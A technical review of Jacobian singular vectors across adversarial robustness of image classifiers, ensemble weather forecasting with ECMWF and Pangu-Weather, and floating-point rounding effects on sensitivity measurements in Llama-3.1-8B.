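Roth and colleagues used ten-round cross-entropy attacks, which fall outside the theorem's conditions, so they tested whether the result still holds approximately. Their main network was a seven-layer convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They set ε to 1.75, the smallest value at which the attack fooled the normally trained network on almost every image.

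They compared adversarial training with two penalties. The global penalty, from earlier work by Yoshida and Miyato, adds up the squared largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices. The product of those singular values bounds σ₁ at every possible input, but the bound can be very loose near real images. The data-dependent penalty applies to σ₁² of the Jacobian at each training image, which the method finds by ten rounds of power iteration. It takes about as much compute as adversarial training. Roth and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to give roughly the same clean accuracy as adversarial training, and they plot most of the results as curves:

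| Training | Clean accuracy | Singular values at test images | Alignment of attacks with v₁ | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.5% | Large | Lower | Almost none at ε = 1.75 |
| Global penalty | 81.5% | Almost unchanged | Lower | Little gain |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | Much smaller | Higher | Large gain |
| Data-dependent penalty | 84.6% | Much smaller | Higher | Equal to adversarial |

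The singular values are those of the Jacobian from the pixels to the last hidden layer, computed on 200 test images and their attacked versions. Attacks on all the trained networks aligned most with this Jacobian's leading singular vectors and less with each later one. A network with random weights did not show this pattern.

Roth and colleagues measured the cosine between the attack perturbation and v₁ of the logit Jacobian on 2,000 test images, varying the size of the attack. In every network the cosine fell as the perturbation grew, as expected when the linear approximation gets worse. The normally trained network departed from linearity at much smaller perturbations than the two robust ones, and its largest singular value rose as the image moved away from its starting point. In the robust networks, the approximation held well up to the ε used in training. The theory therefore describes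 attacks best in networks trained to resist them, and less well in normally trained networks at the perturbation sizes that fool them.

Attacks aligned with v₁ far better than random perturbations, which are a weak baseline. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random perturbation typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any fixed direction. Because the network has only ten logits, the gradient at x must lie in the span of ten right singular vectors. A fairer baseline would be a random direction within that span, which would typically have a cosine of about 0.3 with v₁.

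The shape of the spectrum should also affect the alignment, because the gradient formula weights each direction by its singular value. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained without regularisation and one with a strong penalty on the sum of a weight matrix's singular values. The second network's singular values were much more concentrated in a few directions, which the paper argues makes those directions vulnerable to attack.

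### Attacks in the Fisher metric

The two-class example suggests measuring the change in the predicted probabilities instead of the logits. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, built an attack on this idea. Their one-step spectral attack looks for the perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that maximises the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. For small perturbations, the answer is the top eigenvector of

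G = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i and gᵢ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the pixels. This is the sensitivity matrix for the Fisher metric. Power iteration needs only the products Gη = Σᵢ pᵢ(gᵢ·η)gᵢ. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Zhao and colleagues estimate the sum from a random sample of about 200 draws, which cut the running time from 48 seconds to 3. Since η and −η give the same KL divergence to second order, the attack uses whichever sign raises the loss on the correct class.

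Zhao and colleagues compared it with a single step along the loss gradient. The first two result columns give the mean length of the smallest perturbation that fools the network:

| Dataset | Gradient: smallest length | Fisher: smallest length | Gradient: fooling rate | Fisher: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

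The perturbations are 15 per cent shorter on MNIST but only 2 per cent shorter on ImageNet. The gains may be small partly because the two methods often choose nearly the same direction. With two classes, every gᵢ is a multiple of the gradient of the logit difference, so the top eigenvector of G is the loss gradient, up to sign. With more classes, the methods can differ much only when several rival classes have appreciable probability. The comparison also omits the Euclidean top singular vector, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the metric.

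The eigenvalues may be more useful than the direction. On 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest successful perturbation shrank as the largest eigenvalue grew, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. Zhao and colleagues trained a detector to recognise attacked images from the top 20 eigenvalues, although at most nine can be non-zero with ten classes. The detector scored between 80 and 99, depending on the attack and dataset, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector.

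In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose the largest eigenvalue as a general measure of robustness. They bound it by the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ) times σ₁² of the logit Jacobian. The bound needs an extra factor of 2. For example, if the input is a single number and two equally likely classes have logits with slopes 1 and −1, the eigenvalue is 1 but the stated bound is 0.5. The bound still correctly links the two metrics and implies that the eigenvalue shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

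Zhang and colleagues take high confidence as a sign of a stable region, but this can be misleading when the Jacobian is large. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 10 logits, and a perturbation of length 1 can reduce that lead by 100. The Fisher eigenvalue is about 0.45, and a perturbation of length 0.1 reaches the decision boundary. On a second image, the lead is 1 logit and a perturbation of length 1 can reduce it by 5. The eigenvalue is now about 4.9, more than ten times as large, but reaching the boundary takes a perturbation of length 0.2, twice as long.

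Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use the top Fisher eigenvector to generate training examples, aiming to avoid "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss without changing the predicted class. They report better robustness than existing methods. However, a large KL divergence doesn't ensure a change of class either. Their published algorithm also omits Zhao and colleagues' sign check, so some of its perturbations may make the correct class more likely.

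### What a penalty on the Jacobian buys

Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least m, and σ₁ is at most s everywhere the attacker can reach. The difference between two logits then changes at a rate of at most √2·s, so a perturbation shorter than m/(√2·s) cannot change the prediction. Reducing σ₁ therefore helps only if m does not shrink in proportion. For example, halving all the logits halves both m and s, which leaves every image as easy to attack as before. A network must also respond to its input to classify it, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) finds that classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse.

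In the 2019 experiments, the data-dependent penalty lowered clean accuracy by about nine percentage points on the small network and five on a larger WideResNet. Tsyganov and colleagues applied a similar penalty to a WideResNet without losing accuracy on CIFAR-100, but gained little robustness. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under a weak two-step attack was 20.0 per cent with the penalty and 20.2 per cent without it. Penalising the logits' largest response to any single pixel value, instead of σ₁, raised accuracy under this attack to 23.4 per cent. The loss of clean accuracy can be smaller on easier tasks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports responses two orders of magnitude smaller at a test accuracy of 99.53 per cent, level with the original model, but only after careful tuning.

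Measured robustness also depends on the attack used. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many early defences only hid useful gradients from the attacker, and that AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, became the standard test. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one defended CIFAR-10 network kept 51 per cent accuracy under 50 rounds of PGD but 42 per cent under AutoAttack. The ten-round attacks of Roth and colleagues may also have overstated robustness.

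Roth and colleagues argued that neither FGSM training nor a penalty on the loss gradient could protect against iterated attacks, because a single backward pass approximates v₁ too poorly. Later results only partly support this. In the 2025 experiments, FGSM training gave 62 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 4 brightness levels out of 255, but zero with a limit of 8. The approximation of v₁ would be equally poor at both limits, so the failure at 8 probably has more to do with nonlinearity.

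Gradient penalties also work well in some networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the loss gradient on clean ImageNet images in a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions. Under AutoAttack at 4 levels, the network kept 51.6 per cent accuracy, against 56.1 per cent with adversarial training and zero with normal training. The penalty used about 60 per cent as much compute as adversarial training. It failed on a ResNet-50 with on-off units but worked once they replaced those units with smooth ones, probably because a small gradient at the image tends to stay small nearby in a smooth network, while on-off units can change it abruptly.

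Even in the Swin transformer, the penalty fell further behind adversarial training as the attack grew, trailing by 0.4 percentage points at one level, 1.2 at two and 4.5 at four. The penalty acts only on the slope at the clean image, whereas adversarial training also tests the network at points further away.

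## Singular vectors in weather forecasting, from physical models to Pangu-Weather

A weather forecaster's estimate of today's atmosphere always contains errors, and some grow much faster than others. Since 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used singular vectors to find the fast-growing ones. More recently, two researchers at the German weather service applied a variant of the method to a neural network that predicts the weather.

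### Why forecasters look for fast-growing errors

A forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere based on observations and an earlier forecast. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, to judge how much errors in the analysis could affect the forecast. A wide spread among them suggests that the forecast is uncertain.

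The simplest way to create the starting states is to add random noise to the analysis, but this works badly. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, recalls that when his colleague Tony Hollingsworth tried it, the model damped the noise exponentially. Forecast models contain diffusion terms that smooth out small-scale features, which make up most of uncorrelated noise. An ensemble of a few dozen forecasts also cannot sample every direction in a model with around a billion variables.

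Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, had already measured how unevenly errors can grow. For each two-day window, he ran his model 28 extra times, changing a different variable slightly each time. He divided the differences from the original run by the size of the change to get the columns of the two-day forecast's Jacobian, which he called the error matrix. By the chain rule, he could multiply these matrices to get the Jacobians of longer forecasts. Each Jacobian maps a sphere of equally large starting errors to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes divided by the sphere's radius.

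Over sixteen four-day periods, the largest singular value ranged from 3.7 to 126.3. In the period with the fastest error growth, the second-largest was only 2.5, so nearly all the growth was along one direction. Lorenz's values imply that a typical random error grew about 24-fold in that period and hardly at all in the one with the slowest growth. He saw no obvious feature on the weather maps that distinguished the periods of rapid growth from the others.

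Palmer attributes this variation to nonlinearity. If the state X changes at the rate F(X), a small error δ changes at the rate F′(X)δ, where F′ is the matrix of derivatives of F. When F is nonlinear, F′ depends on X, so how errors grow depends on the day's weather. Forecasters therefore compute new singular vectors for each forecast.

### Tangent-linear models, adjoints and the energy norm

Lorenz's procedure needs one model run per variable, which is too many for a full-sized forecast model. Power iteration and related methods avoid running the model for every variable, but they need a way to multiply by J and Jᵀ, where J is now the Jacobian of the forecast over a fixed time window.

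A tangent-linear model computes Jv by carrying a small error v forward along a reference forecast. Programmers write it by differentiating each step of the forecast model. The adjoint model computes Jᵀw by applying the transposed steps in reverse order, as backpropagation does in a neural network. Both are large programs that developers must maintain alongside the forecast model. ECMWF had an adjoint because it was developing 4D-Var, a method that adjusts the starting state until the forecast fits the observations over a period of time.

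Wind and temperature have different units, so forecasters also need a norm that combines them. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) defines the leading singular vector as the x that maximises

(Jx)ᵀE(Jx) / xᵀDx,

where D measures the error at the start of the window and E measures it at the end. The solutions satisfy JᵀEJx = λDx. This is the eigenvalue problem for the sensitivity matrix, except that D now sets the size of the input change. ECMWF normally uses total energy for both, which adds up squared wind errors, weighted squared temperature errors and a term for surface pressure. With its constants, a temperature error of one degree counts about as much as a wind error of 1.8 metres per second. Palmer defends this norm at the start of the window as a reasonable stand-in for the actual uncertainty of the analysis.

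Palmer turned to singular vectors after finding that eigenvalues could be a misleading guide to how fast disturbances grow. In the late 1980s he compared two large-scale flow patterns over the Pacific and North America in a simple model. Disturbances grew much faster in the pattern with the smaller leading eigenvalue because of non-normality, which wind shear produces throughout the atmosphere. He and Franco Molteni then computed singular vectors for a three-level model. The fastest-growing ones began at small scales and developed within two days into disturbances the size of ordinary weather systems, so they escaped the damping that had removed the random noise. Roberto Buizza and Palmer extended the calculation to ECMWF's forecast model, as in *The singular-vector structure of the atmospheric general circulation* (1995).

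### Singular vectors in today's ensemble

ECMWF still uses singular vectors in its physical model. The version that entered service in May 2026 runs 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast twice a day. It computes the 50 leading singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, over a 48-hour window and at much lower resolution than the forecast. It adds five for each region around a tropical cyclone. The software uses the Lanczos algorithm, which is related to power iteration but keeps every vector it generates, so it can find many singular vectors at once.

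Each forecast in the ensemble receives its own random mixture of these vectors. The calculation gives only the directions of the perturbations, so ECMWF scales their size to the estimated error of the analysis and tunes it until the ensemble has about the right spread. Since 2010, ECMWF has combined the singular vectors with differences between analyses made from slightly altered observations. These differences represent errors that have grown in the past, and the singular vectors represent errors likely to dominate from the second day of the forecast onwards.

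The singular vectors still make a measurable difference. Palmer shows a test from 2017 in which removing them left the ensemble with too little spread, meaning its forecasts differed from one another by less than they typically differed from the actual weather. This is better evidence than his comparison of ECMWF with the British and American centres. Their ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, also had too little spread, but they differed from ECMWF's in other ways as well.

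### Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations

The Jacobian describes how an error grows only while the error is small. As the error gets larger, the ellipsoid distorts, and directions that were perpendicular in the linear phase begin to affect one another. Growth must eventually stop because, as Lorenz noted, an error cannot grow larger than the difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, point out that several methods of choosing ensemble members implicitly assume that the perturbations stay in the linear regime.

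A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2003, removes this assumption. If φ(x) is the state that the full model reaches from x at the end of the window, the CNOP of size h is hv, where v is the unit vector that maximises

‖φ(x + hv) − φ(x)‖.

As h shrinks to zero, v approaches the top singular direction, up to sign. For larger h the two can be very different. For example, let φ(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂² and start at (0, 0). The Jacobian is the row (2, 0), so the top singular direction is (1, 0), and pushes of length up to 1 raise φ most in this direction. At length 3, a push along (1, 0) raises φ by 6, while one along (0, 1), which has no effect to first order, raises it by 9. The best direction is about (0.33, 0.94), which raises it by 10.

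The multi-step attacks of the previous section also search for the most damaging change of a limited size. In a weather model, however, this search requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem for each starting state. *Krylov Methods for Adjoint-Free Singular Vector Based Perturbations in Dynamical Systems* (Winkler, Denhard and Schmitt, 2019) cites evidence that CNOPs outperform singular vectors in a small chaotic test system, but describes them as very computationally demanding. It proposes a method that needs less computation and uses the full nonlinear model without a general-purpose optimiser.

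### Singular vectors without an adjoint

Winkler and colleagues replace the Jacobian with a matrix A, in which each column describes how the full model responds to a change of fixed size h in one variable. Lorenz built his error matrix the same way, using very small changes. Winkler and colleagues assume that the model is smooth enough that its response to a combination of changes is roughly the same combination of its responses to the individual changes. One extra forecast then approximates the product of A with any given vector, so they never compute the columns themselves.

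Power iteration would also need products with Aᵀ, which require an adjoint. The Arnoldi method needs only A. It works here because a forecast takes in an atmospheric state and returns another one, so the output of one round can serve as the input of the next:

1. Draw a random perturbation q₁ and scale it to length 1.
2. Add hq₁ to the starting state, run the forecast, and subtract the unperturbed forecast.
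3. Remove from the difference the parts that lie along perturbations already used, and record the size of each part in a small matrix H.
4. Scale the remainder to length 1 and use it as the next perturbation.
5. After m rounds, compute the singular value decomposition of H and convert its right singular vectors back into weather patterns, as mixtures of q₁ to qₘ.

The perturbations span a Krylov subspace, the space generated by q₁, Aq₁, A²q₁ and so on. Each forecast damps some parts of the noise and amplifies others, so later perturbations increasingly resemble patterns the model can sustain.

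Dropping the adjoint can make the method miss the leading singular vectors. Repeated multiplication by A pulls vectors towards its leading eigenvectors, which can be far from the leading singular vectors in a non-normal system. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), the Arnoldi method stops at once if it starts from (1, 0), because the matrix leaves that vector unchanged, and it returns a largest singular value of 1 instead of 10.1. A random start avoids this failure in two dimensions, but a small subspace of a very large system can still miss the direction that is about to grow.

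Winkler and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the singular values. The bound is small if A is close to normal or the subspace is large enough. Their two test systems were nearly normal by the measure they used, unlike the sheared flows that Palmer describes. In the larger one, a shallow-water model with 1,587 variables, the calculation in a 40-dimensional subspace took about 2 per cent of the computing time of the full calculation. The resulting perturbation had 69 per cent of the exponential growth of A's true top singular vector when the method started from differences between recent states, but 44 per cent when it started from random noise.

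### Results on Pangu-Weather

In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) applied the method to Pangu-Weather, a transformer from Huawei trained on decades of reconstructed weather. They used the version that forecasts 24 hours ahead in a single step. Pangu-Weather's developers report that it runs more than 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's physical model, which makes it practical to run dozens of extra forecasts.

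They perturbed temperature and wind north of 35 degrees latitude, about 13 million variables, and measured the size of each perturbation by its energy. Eight noise patterns and twelve rounds gave a 96-dimensional subspace. They repeated the calculation every day from December 2024 to February 2025 and followed each perturbation for a week.

On 15 January 2025, just under a third of the 96 singular values were above 1, and the first was much larger than the rest. The leading patterns changed temperature mainly near the ground and wind mainly in the jet streams, where errors can easily gain energy. When Winkler and Denhard perturbed the whole globe in another run, the patterns faded from the tropics and became concentrated in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres.

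Averaged over the three months, the singular vectors grew from the first day. Random noise shrank sharply in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to return to its original size. By then, the remaining noise had formed patterns much like the singular vectors. Winkler and Denhard attribute the early shrinkage to the network's architecture, which filters out noise by compressing the atmosphere into a much smaller internal representation. They also cite Selz and Craig, who found that error growth in Pangu-Weather does not depend on the size of the initial error, while a physical model strongly amplifies very small errors. Pangu-Weather's singular vectors therefore describe the network's sensitivities, which need not match the atmosphere's.

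The experiment shows that the method finds growing directions, but not that it finds the fastest-growing ones. The first and seventeenth singular vectors grew at nearly the same rate, and the top three had only a slight advantage. Winkler and Denhard suggest that 96 dimensions are too few to contain a wide range of growth rates. Random noise is also a weak baseline. A harder test would compare the method with singular vectors computed using the transpose, which backpropagation can in principle supply for a neural network. Winkler and Denhard have not yet tested whether ensembles built from their perturbations give better forecasts.

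### Bred vectors

Bred vectors are an older way to find growing errors without an adjoint. The forecaster adds a perturbation, runs the model for a few hours, subtracts the unperturbed forecast, scales the difference back to the perturbation's original size, and repeats. The American weather service adopted this method at about the same time as ECMWF adopted singular vectors. Palmer likens it to finding an eigenvector by power iteration. In the 2-by-2 example, the method converges to (1, 0), which does not grow. In the atmosphere, bred vectors capture errors that have grown recently, which are usually not the ones that will grow most over the next two days.

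Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared bred vectors with noise in three neural networks, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO. They built ensembles of 50 forecasts for August 2022, when there were floods in Pakistan and a heatwave in China. Two of their methods used vectors bred over three six-hour rounds, and two used random noise that varied gradually across the map.

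The bred vectors did no better than the random noise, which scored slightly better globally. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GraphCast scored about 0.86 at predicting extreme rain in Pakistan a day ahead, with either bred or random perturbations. SFNO scored below 0.44 with every method. The choice of network explained most of the variation in accuracy, and the choice of perturbation explained less than 10 per cent. The perturbation had a larger effect on the ensemble's spread on the first day.

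Almeida and colleagues conclude that a perturbation's exact pattern matters less than its size, provided that the pattern is smooth. This suggests that smooth noise would be a stricter baseline for the Pangu-Weather experiment, whose noise had no large-scale structure for the network to preserve. Part of the singular vectors' advantage there may come from their smoothness.

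## Rounding errors along the singular directions of Llama-3.1-8B

The Jacobian describes how a model responds to arbitrarily small changes in its input, so its predictions should become more accurate as the changes get smaller. On a computer, this holds only down to a certain size because the computer rounds the numbers it stores. Islam and colleagues changed the input of Llama-3.1-8B along the Jacobian's singular directions. With changes of size 0.1, directions with larger singular values generally had larger effects, but at 10⁻¹⁰ every direction had about the same effect.

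### Floating-point rounding

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but with three digits the computer stores 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

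Single precision, or FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away. The gap is smaller for smaller numbers, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ near 0.01. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, where the gap just above 1 is about 0.001 in FP16 and 0.008 in BF16.

These gaps are large enough to change what a model writes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics cards and in how many prompts were processed at once. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit and so should give the same answer every time. On a set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups was 0.94 percentage points in BF16 and 0.13 in FP32.

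### The directional condition number

Islam and colleagues measure sensitivity with the absolute directional condition number. For an input x and a unit vector v it is

κ(x, v) = ‖J(x)v‖,

the factor by which the Jacobian stretches v. For the singular vector vₖ it equals σₖ. They estimate it by running the model twice:

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

Here x is an input embedding, the 4,096 numbers that represent a token before the first layer, and f(x) is the final hidden state, which the unembedding matrix turns into logits. With exact arithmetic, D(ε, vₖ) would approach σₖ as ε shrinks.

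The main experiments used single precision, and the results for individual singular directions appear to come from one prompt, "The capital of France is". The two largest singular values are 615.3 and 386.9, the 50th is 31.1, and the last is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With a largest singular value of 615.3, a single-precision decomposition has errors of around 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the true last value may be zero.

At ε = 0.1, directions with larger singular values mostly produced larger changes from layer to layer. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ this ordering disappeared, and perturbations along singular directions from both ends of the spectrum, single coordinates and a random direction all grew in much the same way. Islam and colleagues report values of D above a million. No direction can have a true condition number above σ₁, which is 615.3, so D no longer measures the Jacobian at this scale.

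They also searched for the largest push along each direction that leaves every bit of the final hidden state unchanged. This threshold averaged 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹ over all 4,096 singular vectors, with a standard deviation of 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The thresholds for v₁, v₅₀ and v₄₀₉₆ differed by at most a factor of about three.

A second search covered 1,000 angles in the plane of v₁ and v₂. The threshold's boundary was an irregular polygon, rather than the ellipse expected if the singular values set the threshold. Across angles, the threshold ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹. This is a factor of four, as the paper's caption states, although its text gives four orders of magnitude. The mean threshold in this plane was about 40 per cent of the mean over all directions, so the two leading directions may be slightly more fragile than most.

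### Why the threshold ignores the singular values

Islam and colleagues say in their discussion that the nearly uniform thresholds contradict classical conditioning theory. Earlier in the paper, they say that their results do not concern the ideal condition number, which is a property of a function of real numbers. The earlier statement is the better reading of the results, because rounding alone can explain the collapse.

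Rounding first affects the input. A push of size 10⁻¹⁰ spread equally over all 4,096 coordinates changes each by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². If an embedding entry is 0.01, the nearest other representable number is hundreds of times further away, so the addition leaves the entry unchanged. Only entries very close to zero, where the gaps between representable numbers are smaller, can change, and they change by whole multiples of the gap. The model then receives an input that differs from x in only a few entries, so the push can stop pointing along v before it reaches the first layer.

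Each layer then adds new rounding errors. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) bounds the error in the parts of a transformer by adding the new rounding error to the inherited error multiplied by a condition number. The later layers' Jacobians therefore still help determine how much rounding errors grow, but the errors do not start along the direction the experimenter chose. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that the squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth in Qwen3-14B, another open language model.

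Dividing by ε makes the remaining noise look enormous. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, give the standard bound for a function φ of one variable whose computed values are off by at most η. If one estimates its slope from two points a distance h apart, the error is at most about

|φ″|h/2 + 2η/h.

The first term comes from the function's curvature and shrinks with h, while the second comes from noise and grows as h shrinks. If rounding moves the output by 10⁻⁴, a push of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an apparent amplification of a million, even when the true amplification is close to zero.

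Islam and colleagues observed this pattern on more prompts when they increased a push along one sensitive direction in tiny steps. They used 100 prompts from each of two datasets: TruthfulQA, which tests general knowledge, and AdvBench, which contains harmful requests. The median slope between neighbouring steps was zero, while the mean was 8.8 million on TruthfulQA and 3.8 million on AdvBench, because the output stayed constant over most steps and occasionally jumped. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, behaved the same way on ten prompts from each dataset. The plateaus and jumps are therefore much better supported than the collapse of the singular ranking, which this test did not examine.

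Changing the number format further supports the rounding explanation. The transition moved to larger pushes in BF16 and to much smaller ones in double precision, which is finer than FP32. If the collapse came from the smooth function that the program approximates, finer arithmetic would not have moved it.

### Decisions near a tie

Rounding changes the next token only when another token's logit is close to the highest one, so Islam and colleagues chose an embedding at which the top two logits were almost equal. They moved it in three planes, each containing v₁ and one of v₂, v₁₀ and v₄₀₉₆. In each plane, they used a grid reaching 10⁻⁸ in every direction with steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit at each point.

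The winner differed in 16.1 per cent of pairs of neighbouring cells in the first plane, 16.3 per cent in the second and 15.4 per cent in the third, and each plane broke up into 779 to 866 regions. A single straight boundary across such a grid would separate at most about 0.5 per cent of neighbouring pairs. By the linear approximation, even the largest pushes on the grid would move the final hidden state by less than 10⁻⁵. In the 100-prompt test on AdvBench, tiny pushes moved it by about 10⁻⁴, so rounding could easily outweigh the Jacobian's contribution here.

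This result concerns one constructed near-tie, whereas the top token led by more than 0.5 logits on average in the 100-prompt tests. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state that if token a leads token b by m logits, b overtakes a exactly when the error in b's logit minus the error in a's exceeds m. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the outputs diverged on 59. The hidden-state errors were about the same whether or not the outputs diverged, but the median lead was about 10⁻⁵ at the steps where they diverged and 5.9 at matched steps where they agreed.

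Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise the size of the error. On medical questions, they found that answers rarely flipped until the hidden-state error passed a threshold, then flipped much more often. The two findings are compatible because either a larger error or a smaller lead can satisfy the condition.

### Recovering the singular value by averaging

Islam and colleagues propose averaging to remove the rounding noise from D. They add small random shifts r₁ to rₙ, of size 10⁻⁹ along the direction under test, to both the pushed and the unpushed input, and average each set of outputs before subtracting:

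D̄ = ‖(1/n) Σⱼ f(x + εv + rⱼ) − (1/n) Σⱼ f(x + rⱼ)‖ / ε.

With one shift, the estimate was above 900. It fell to about 600 with 10 shifts, close to the true value of 615.3, and changed little with 100 or 4,000. The estimate with 100 shifts requires 200 runs of the model.

They attribute the improvement to rounding errors that vary at random between runs. But Thinking Machines points out that a language model's forward pass gives exactly the same result when the whole batch of inputs is the same, so repeating it would repeat its errors. The random shifts make the errors differ, and averaging then cancels part of them.

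The published test covers only the top direction, where the signal is strongest. If the noise is perpendicular to the signal, an estimate of 900 against a true value of 615 implies noise of about 660. Averaging over n shifts divides the noise by √n, so reducing it to a tenth of σ₅₀ at the same ε would take about 45,000 shifts. Increasing ε is easier, since the noise in D is proportional to 1/ε.

Automatic differentiation avoids dividing by ε, but rounding can still distort its results. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared BF16 and FP32 gradients in the first 12 layers of Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model that also accepts images. On five image prompts, the cosine between the two gradients ranged from −0.20 to 0.37, so they were nearly unrelated. On one prompt, noise of 10⁻⁷ times a token's typical activation size almost exactly reversed the FP32 gradient. This noise is a poor model of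 FP32 rounding because it changes small entries by far more than rounding would. Noise scaled to each entry instead had almost no effect on image prompts. Gradients on short text prompts stayed stable even with the noise scaled to the whole token. Still, the BF16 results suggest checking any singular direction computed in 16-bit arithmetic against a higher-precision calculation.

### Hidden differences in generated text

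The measurements so far concern a single pass through the model. When a model writes, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so one different token can change everything that follows. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how a small difference leads to a different token. They added random perturbations of length 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the prompt embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, then compared pairs of greedy outputs. They do not state how many prompts they used.

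In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs at first generated the same tokens, and the difference between them was detectable only in the hidden states, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually the runs generated different tokens, and their hidden states quickly moved apart.

Other experiments show the same delay without a deliberate perturbation. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 greedy answers to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. All were identical for 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In total, there were 80 distinct answers. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), changing the batch size from 1 to 32 in BF16 changed a token within 4 to 14 steps on all three prompts. In FP32, the same change had no effect on the tokens within 128 steps. The prompts were chosen for their margins between the top tokens, so these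 figures do not show how often outputs diverge on ordinary prompts.

Jaca and colleagues interpret the sudden separation as a sign of chaos, in which nearby states move apart exponentially. However, the separation they found jumped instead of growing smoothly, and exponential curves usually fit it poorly. Any model that feeds a discrete choice back into its input can produce such jumps when that choice changes.

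To test the role of attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, they restricted each token to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows they diverged almost immediately, and with very long ones they diverged later. At intermediate lengths, the runs produced identical tokens until the perturbed prompt left the window, and then never diverged. The model's continued access to the altered prompt therefore sustains the hidden difference.

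Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical instability explains the failure rates of 23 to 31 per cent reported for some systems that combine several language models. They did not run any such systems, so their experiments cannot separate rounding from other causes of failure.

### The usable range of push sizes

A singular direction is informative when the response it predicts is larger than the rounding noise. The table takes 10⁻⁴ as the noise in the final hidden state, the approximate figure from the AdvBench test, and computes the push at which the linear response εσₖ reaches it:

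| Direction | Singular value | Push at which the response equals the noise |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 615.3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| v₂ | 386.9 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| v₅₀ | 31.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| v₄₀₉₆ | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 30,000 |

These are rough estimates that combine one prompt's singular values with noise from other prompts. On TruthfulQA the largest drift was about 140 times as large, which would raise the limit for v₁ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The last direction has no usable range, because the linear approximation would fail long before its predicted response exceeded the noise.

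The upper limit is less certain. At a push of 0.1 along v₁, the linear response would be 61.5. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that the final hidden states of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 140, so this response would be over 40 per cent of the state's length. Linearity can fail at that size, as it did in normally trained image classifiers. Islam and colleagues show that the ranking broadly held at 0.1, but they do not show that the response was 61.5.

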